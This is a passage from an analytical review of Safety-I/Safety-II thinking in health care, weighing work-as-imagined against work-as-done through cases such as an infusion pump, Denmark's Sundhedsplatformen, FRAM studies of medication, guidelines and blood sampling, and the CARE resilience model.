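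Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish two ways this can fail. The machine may not understand an input because its rules do not cover it, as when the nurse presses a key that has no function, and it then does nothing or moves to a default state. Or the machine may misunderstand the input. Suppose the nurse enters 5, meaning 5 millilitres per minute, and the pump takes it as 5 millilitres per hour. The pump follows its rules exactly, but the patient gets the drug at a sixtieth of the intended rate.

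The pump's output is also the nurse's input, because the nurse reads the display before deciding what to press. For the system to work as designed, the nurse must respond to each display with an input that the pump accepts. The designer therefore assumes a function h: O → *I* (the letter h is added here), which treats the nurse as a second automaton. But what a nurse does also depends on the context, such as how the patient looks, and no designer can list every context, so there is a gap between imagined and actual work.

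Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that design "forces the human user to function as a finite state automaton". This is too strong. The pump limits what the nurse can enter, but the nurse can still ring the pharmacist or disconnect the pump. Designers can also have the pump prompt the nurse to confirm the unit, or add a way to undo the last entry. These features make misunderstandings easier to catch without requiring designers to foresee every context.

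Automation also changes the work around the machine. Hollnagel and Dekker criticise the "substitution principle", the assumption that one part of a system can replace another without side effects. This assumption generally holds only when the parts do not interact, and people at work nearly always interact.

Hollnagel told PSNet about a Danish case in which health care managers bought an expensive computer system, expecting doctors to dictate their records and hospitals to need fewer secretaries. The managers dismissed nearly all the secretaries, but had to hire many back about two years later.

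He did not name the system, but he may have meant Sundhedsplatformen, an electronic record system that hospitals in the Copenhagen region began to use in 2016. Denmark's national auditor, Rigsrevisionen, criticised the region in its *Report on Sundhedsplatformen* for introducing the system without a clear picture of how it would affect hospital activity. The auditor put the investment at 2.8 billion kroner and noted that doctors had to take over some of the secretaries' registration work.

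If this is the system he meant, his account is exaggerated. Region Hovedstaden (2017), the regional authority, confirmed that it was cutting secretaries' posts because doctors and nurses now entered information themselves instead of dictating it, but it still employed more than 2,400 secretaries. It later set aside 22 million kroner, enough for about 55 posts, but the number of secretaries still fell from 2,185 to 2,135 during 2018, according to its progress note on the money, *Statusnotat vedr. bevilling på 22 mio. kr. til opgaver for lægesekretærer*. The region's psychiatric service also reported that secretaries had less to do after the system arrived.

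The milder version still illustrates the problem with substitution. Danish hospital owners had predicted that electronic records would make up to half of medical secretaries redundant. *The work practice of medical secretaries* studied what secretaries actually did, found that their duties varied greatly, and described them as the organisational "glue" between other professional groups. An owner who thought of secretaries mainly as typists would have missed this. At one hospital in the Copenhagen region, the extra money paid for six secretaries to do a new job, which was to help clinical staff use the system correctly and take work off the doctors.

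The technology did not make the cuts necessary. Nørby and Richter reported in an answer to the Danish parliament that neighbouring Region Zealand had introduced the same system without cutting secretaries' posts as a result.

Hollnagel advises spending more time thinking about the consequences of new technology before adopting it. That would help, but some consequences are hard to foresee. *Implementing Large-Scale Electronic Health Records*, which compares the introduction of the Epic record system in Denmark and Finland, found that the consequences became apparent only after the launch, when staff were mostly fending off problems. Managers who expect to be partly wrong could keep the secretaries until they have seen how the work changes.

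## How resilience engineering and health care took up the distinction

### From air traffic control to hospitals

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, published a white paper on Safety-I and Safety-II in 2013. In it, Hollnagel and colleagues acknowledge that 2012 was aviation's safest year on record but doubt that the same thinking will cope with more traffic. They argue that safety managers still rely on assumptions from the 1970s that procedures are complete and correct, that staff act as trained, and that designers have foreseen every contingency. They say these assumptions were probably never quite true but were reasonable when systems were simpler.

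Airport traffic in 15 EU countries more than doubled between 1978 and 2008, and the record year came after that growth. Either the old methods coped better than the white paper suggests, or pilots and controllers were making up for the methods' shortcomings. The accident figures cannot show which. According to the white paper, air traffic management also cannot be meaningfully broken down into its parts. That is hard to reconcile with the 2015 health care version, which classed aviation as tractable.

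In 2017, EUROCONTROL devoted an issue of its magazine *HindSight* to work-as-imagined and work-as-done. By then, health care researchers had published three volumes of *Resilient Health Care*. The first (2013) gave the rationale and basic concepts, and the second described the everyday adjustments that keep care safe. In the third, Braithwaite and colleagues examined the connections between the sharp end and the blunt end.

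### Volume 3 and its disagreements

Volume 3 came out in 2016, though many people cite it as 2017. Its subtitle is *Reconciling Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, and its three parts cover problems, applications, and methods and solutions. One chapter discusses patients as go-betweens for the two ends. Another examines whether health care systems stay resilient to the detriment of the people who work in them, a harm that is easy to miss when looking only at how well staff adjust.

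In his prologue, Hollnagel asks why expectations of how work should be done "never correspond exactly" to how people do it. Deutsch (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, cites the prologue for the point that designers, managers and regulators base design, training and control on what they believe about work. Their false beliefs can therefore end up in equipment and rules.

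The prologue's question assumes a permanent gap, but the chapter on simulation, which Deutsch co-wrote, has "Closing the Gap" in its title. Deutsch's own article is more cautious and describes a complete understanding of work-as-done as unattainable. In a simulation, staff treat a manikin instead of a patient, sometimes in their own ward, and then discuss what happened. Deutsch thinks this may come closest to reproducing actual work, particularly for uncommon events, which an observer could wait months to see.

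Deutsch also warns that people behave differently when they know somebody is watching, but a team in a simulation also knows it is being watched. Simulation is probably better at showing whether staff *can* follow a procedure with the equipment at hand than whether they usually do.

The chapter on training uses Hollnagel's word "realigning" for what training might achieve, and the chapter on procedures raises the question of whether a "resilient" procedure is an oxymoron. Realigning is compatible with a permanent gap, since people can keep bringing imagined and actual work closer together without ever making them match. Talk of closing the gap is compatible with a permanent one only if it means closing one particular gap for a while.

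The contributors also disagree about Lean. Hollnagel faults it, like Taylorism, for treating departures from the prescribed way of working as wrong, and Sheps and Cardiff call it a potential threat to Safety-II in their chapter's title. But Saurin, Rosso and Colligan say in the first chapter that Lean and resilience engineering both attribute the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done to the system's complexity rather than faulty human performance.

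Both views of Lean could be correct. A Lean manager may accept that complexity causes the gap and still try to close it by standardising the work. Saurin, Rosso and Colligan themselves describe Lean as a way to eliminate waste by minimising variability, including variability from suppliers and customers. They also point out that some Lean techniques help people adjust, such as visual controls, which let staff see the state of the work at a glance. Whether Lean forces compliance in a given hospital probably depends on which techniques the managers choose and how they respond when someone departs from the standard.

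### How FRAM maps work

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a common tool for comparing imagined and actual work. The analyst lists the activities that make up a job, called functions, and describes each by up to six aspects. The definitions below follow *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015). The last column adds an invented example, in which a nurse gives a patient heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

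| Aspect | Meaning | Example: give heparin |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it acts on | A doctor's order |
| Output | The result | The patient has had the dose |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function can start | The nurse has confirmed who the patient is |
| Resource | The people and materials needed | A nurse, a syringe, the heparin |
| Control | What guides or monitors the function | The hospital's medication procedure |
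| Time | Any time limits | The dose is due at 8 p.m. |

On the diagram, each function is a hexagon with one corner for each aspect, and lines connect the output of one function to an aspect of another. For example, the output of stocking the pharmacy is heparin, which is a resource for giving the dose. The analyst then asks how each output might vary, perhaps by being too late or inaccurate, and follows the lines to see which other functions that variation would affect.

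Saurin, Rosso and Colligan used FRAM to study medication in the emergency department of a university hospital in southern Brazil. The department has 41 adult and 9 paediatric beds but usually holds two or three times as many patients, some on stretchers in corridors. Its pharmacy receives drugs from the hospital's main warehouse once a week.

Variability could spread through such a department as follows. Suppose a weekly delivery contains too little heparin. A nurse goes to another ward to borrow some and comes back late. Meanwhile, a colleague has moved the patient to a different corridor to make room. Now in a hurry, the nurse checks the name less carefully than usual and gives the heparin to the wrong person.

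Each of these variations is ordinary and would probably have been harmless by itself. Hollnagel calls this kind of build-up functional resonance. Variation can also die out, as it would have here if the nurse had stopped to check the patient's wristband.

Saurin, Rosso and Colligan drew on 18 interviews, about 110 hours of observation over six months, and documents such as operating procedures and adverse event reports. They used the same material to make a value stream map, a Lean diagram that follows a product and its accompanying information from start to finish. Their map followed heparin and the painkiller dipyrone from the warehouse to the patient. Such a map is well suited to finding where a drug sits waiting. FRAM can also include things that do not travel with the drug, such as whether a nurse is free to give it.

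To complete the value stream exercise, the researchers would have had to design a better flow and plan how to introduce it. The department's managers had not yet agreed to this, so the comparison describes the work without testing an improvement.

### Two guidelines and a blood sample

Clay-Williams and colleagues applied FRAM to two draft guidelines for intensive care units before they took effect. The Danish guideline covered moving patients from intensive care to a medical ward. Ward staff thought patients were arriving too early, while intensive care staff thought the ward did not prepare well enough. Clinicians from both groups spent an hour and a half building a model with a researcher and identified nine functions.

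The main purpose of this guideline was to make patients and relatives feel secure about the move, but none of the nine functions served that purpose. Many functions also depended on a meeting, called at short notice, between a doctor and a nurse from each department. When the clinicians saw how many functions depended on it, they decided that the meeting was unrealistic and looked for another solution.

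The Australian guideline used green, amber and red to show how full the unit was, so that surgeons would know whether they could book operations. A researcher found 22 functions in the text, many of which produced outputs that no other function used. The guideline did not require anyone to tell the surgeons when the unit had spare beds. The revised version had 20 functions, including new ones for telling them. Here too, the clinicians dropped a planning meeting that they could not realistically hold every day.

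FRAM did help to expose these faults, but the study has two weaknesses as evidence. First, the researchers call the Danish model a model of work-as-done, but it showed how clinicians imagined future transfers. The study therefore compared the guideline's assumptions with the expectations of people closer to the work, who are likely to be better informed but can still be wrong.

Second, Clay-Williams and colleagues did not measure whether staff followed the new guidelines or whether patients did better. They say that the real work took place in the discussions and that FRAM was "merely a tool" for them. The study had no comparison, so nobody can tell whether the clinicians would have found the same faults by reading the drafts aloud together.

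Hollnagel and his co-authors hope that better guidelines will reduce the need for workarounds, which they say may harm safety and quality.

*Blood sampling* (Pickup, Atkinson and colleagues, 2017), which Hollnagel also co-wrote, examined how hospital staff take blood. A common danger is "wrong blood in tube", in which the label names one patient but the blood comes from another. If staff rely on such a sample for a transfusion, the patient may receive incompatible blood. In 2014, Scotland had one "wrong blood in tube" incident for every 7,583 successful samples.

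The researchers watched staff take blood 50 times in four Scottish hospitals, interviewed 15 people, and analysed 61 incident reports from a year of national data. Their FRAM model had 31 functions. Labelling the sample depended on seven other functions, more than any other function did, so variation in any of those seven could affect it.

In outpatient clinics, staff typically completed the request and printed the labels before calling the patient in, and could use the paperwork to check the patient's identity. In an emergency, they often took the blood first and printed the labels afterwards, so that an unavailable computer would not delay treatment. This saved time, but staff then had no request or label to check the patient's identity against when they drew the blood.

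In clinics, patients wore no wristbands, and staff sometimes forgot to check the identity of patients they thought they knew. Staff also had to label transfusion samples by hand, writing neatly in boxes about two millimetres high on a curved tube.

These findings explain variation in the work better than a count of incidents would, and they suggest obvious repairs, such as larger boxes. But Pickup and colleagues did not test any repair, and they call their work a pilot study. Doctors were involved in 42% of the incidents, yet only two of the 50 observations were of doctors. The researchers interviewed six doctors to compensate, so they learned about doctors' work largely from what doctors told them, which in Shorrock's terms is closer to work-as-disclosed than to work-as-done. The 42% also does not show that doctors are more error-prone, because nobody knew how many samples each profession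 took.

### Newer attempts to change the work

Researchers have since applied FRAM to sepsis, handovers, discharge and many other processes, according to *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a 2026 study of infusions in a veterinary hospital. In two recent Dutch projects, researchers described the process and also asked staff to improve it.

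In *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects*, Luijcks, Visser and colleagues (2025) studied how two university hospitals managed blood thinners around operations. Staff found the FRAM diagrams confusing, so the researchers replaced them with diagrams closer to flowcharts. They also left out the later steps of FRAM, in which the analyst assesses variability and its effects. Staff could work with the simplified version, but it lacked what distinguishes FRAM from an ordinary process map.

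The hospitals tried two changes for six weeks. Pharmacy assistants phoned patients a week before surgery, instead of the day before, to check their medication. The surgeon and anaesthetist also met a week ahead to discuss each patient, joined by a pharmacist at one hospital and the planner at the other. Luijcks and colleagues tracked corrections to medication lists and called the effect promising, but the trial was too short to show whether the changes would last.

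Staff at the first hospital liked the changes more than staff at the second, where a surgeon said the meeting added little. The planner there was already dealing with the problem informally by closely monitoring patients' blood thinners, and the new meeting partly duplicated this work. This supports Hollnagel's advice to find out how work succeeds before changing it, but it also shows that a team can map the work in detail and still underestimate what one person is doing.

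Van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026) studied how staff check a patient's medication list at discharge in *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis*. The study was part of a larger project covering nine wards in eight Dutch hospitals. They interviewed 63 nurses, doctors and pharmacy technicians and built 17 models, some from guidelines and protocols and some from the interviews. The work staff described involved more activities and people than the protocols did, and was less linear.

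Eight of the nine wards proposed or made improvements. One hospital introduced a single procedure for weekend discharges, and one ward wanted to replace an outdated protocol. Two wards planned to remind doctors of things they were already supposed to do, such as checking medication before discharge. A traditional safety office might have suggested the same reminders. Staff can use FRAM to find where practice departs from a protocol, but they still have to decide whether to change the practice or the protocol.

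The researchers had planned a randomised trial in which wards would start using FRAM one after another, to compare safety before and after. The pandemic forced them to drop this design, so they did not measure FRAM's effect on safety. They also could not observe the wards in person or follow up the proposed improvements. Only one ward completed a written action plan, and staff on some wards saw no urgent reason to analyse the process.

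*A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, a 2025 action research study, gives a more encouraging account from an emergency department. The researchers observed how clinicians differed in making diagnoses, identified good practices, and introduced changes that staff readily adopted. Some changes spread to other specialties. This uptake is an achievement, given how many guidelines staff ignore, but it doesn't show that diagnoses became safer. The researchers left the broader effect on diagnostic safety for future work.

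### Whether to narrow the gap or help people live with it

These projects mostly assume that improvement means bringing imagined and actual work closer together. Anderson, Ross and colleagues question this assumption in *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* (2016). In the CARE (Concepts for Applying Resilience Engineering) model, work-as-imagined is an intended match between the demands on a hospital and its capacity to meet them. Work-as-done consists of the adjustments staff make when demand and capacity do not match.

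Anderson and colleagues think that some misalignment between protocol and everyday work "will always exist", so they ask whether hospitals should try to align the two or improve people's capacity to adapt. The choice affects spending, because a hospital might rewrite its protocols to improve alignment or pay for spare staff to increase capacity to adapt.

The model also has feedback loops, so good adjustments can have unexpected consequences. Managers may write a successful workaround into a protocol, which staff will then have to adjust when conditions change. Or they may see that a ward copes well and decide it can run with fewer staff, which removes the slack that let it cope.

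In *Understanding complex work using an extension of the resilience CARE model* (2022), Sanford, Lavelle and colleagues analysed 88.5 hours of observation on five wards of a London hospital to see how often staff have to adjust. They counted 365 mismatches between demand and capacity, about one every 15 minutes. For 212 of these, they identified a matching adjustment, such as a nurse borrowing a glucose meter from the next ward or a doctor writing notes on paper because the computer was broken.

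These numbers are good evidence that adjustment is part of normal work. They do not show that all of it is unavoidable, since some adjustments respond to problems a hospital can fix, such as a broken computer. They also do not show how often adjustments succeed, because Sanford and colleagues classified the adjustments but did not track patient outcomes.

The wider literature has the same limitation. Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Resilient Health Care*, reviewed 36 studies published up to April 2019. Of these, 29 used only qualitative methods and seven also used quantitative ones. Iflaifel and colleagues found broad agreement on what resilience means, but concluded that researchers still had to develop, test and evaluate interventions.

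Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) explain in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* that it is difficult to get from a description of variability to an intervention because FRAM gives little guidance on how to do so. In his book on the method, Hollnagel advises people to "dampen" variability that is getting out of control, but he does not make clear how to do this without going back to constraints.

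Verhagen and colleagues propose several remedies. They say hospitals should standardise processes that are repeatable and controllable, and leave more discretion where patients and conditions vary a lot. They also suggest studying everyday work on topics already flagged in incident reports, so that staff do not have an endless number of successes to examine. Investigators of an incident could ask what was ordinary about the case as well as what was unusual. Doctors who meet to discuss deaths and complications could also discuss patients who faced similar risks and did well.

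Comparing similar patients would partly answer Leveson's objection that people learn little from success. If two patients had the same complication and only one died, doctors can look for what differed, which they can't do with only a list of successes.

Verhagen and colleagues also reinterpret some well-known successes, such as the Michigan Keystone project, in which intensive care units reduced bloodstream infections from catheters. Many people credited a checklist, but teams also redesigned their daily practices or customised the checklist to suit their units, which Verhagen and colleagues read as aligning imagined and actual work. The reading is plausible, but the project combined a checklist, a supply cart and a change of culture, so its results cannot show how much the alignment contributed.

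The remaining problem is how to measure success. Verhagen and colleagues consider it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, since that is how people measure Safety-I. They suggest adapting methods from education, where a portfolio can document how a person's skills develop. A hospital might keep one to document its ability to learn from experience.

The paradox is weaker than it looks, because the two definitions of safety are arithmetically so close that a successful Safety-II programme should eventually reduce harm. Adherence to protocols is a poor measure of success, since the programme may change the protocols. Deaths, infections and medication errors remain fair tests, and a portfolio could help explain those results but not replace them.
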